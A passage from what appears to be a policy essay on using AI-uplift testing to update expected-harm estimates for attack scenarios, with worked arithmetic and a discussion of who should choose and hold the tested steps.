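Keeping the probability and the loss in one calculation would also let officials update it without repeating the exercise. Suppose the repairs have cut the loss to 60 units and the expected harm to 2.16. Testers then find that a newly released model raises the chance of step 3 from 0.3 to 0.5. The chance of the whole chain rises to 6%, and the expected harm rises to 0.06 × 60, or 3.6 units, which is what it was before the repairs. Officials who looked only at the exercise would still believe the country had become safer.

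The list of steps would be sensitive, because an attacker could use it to see where AI helps most. Most scenario writers would need only the labels, so the test results could stay with a few trusted agents, as the TOPOFF 2000 scenario did. Developers shouldn't choose which steps to test, since a company could pick the ones at which its model does badly. A government institute could choose them, but it would depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which are the ones that scenario writers working a year in advance most need to anticipate.
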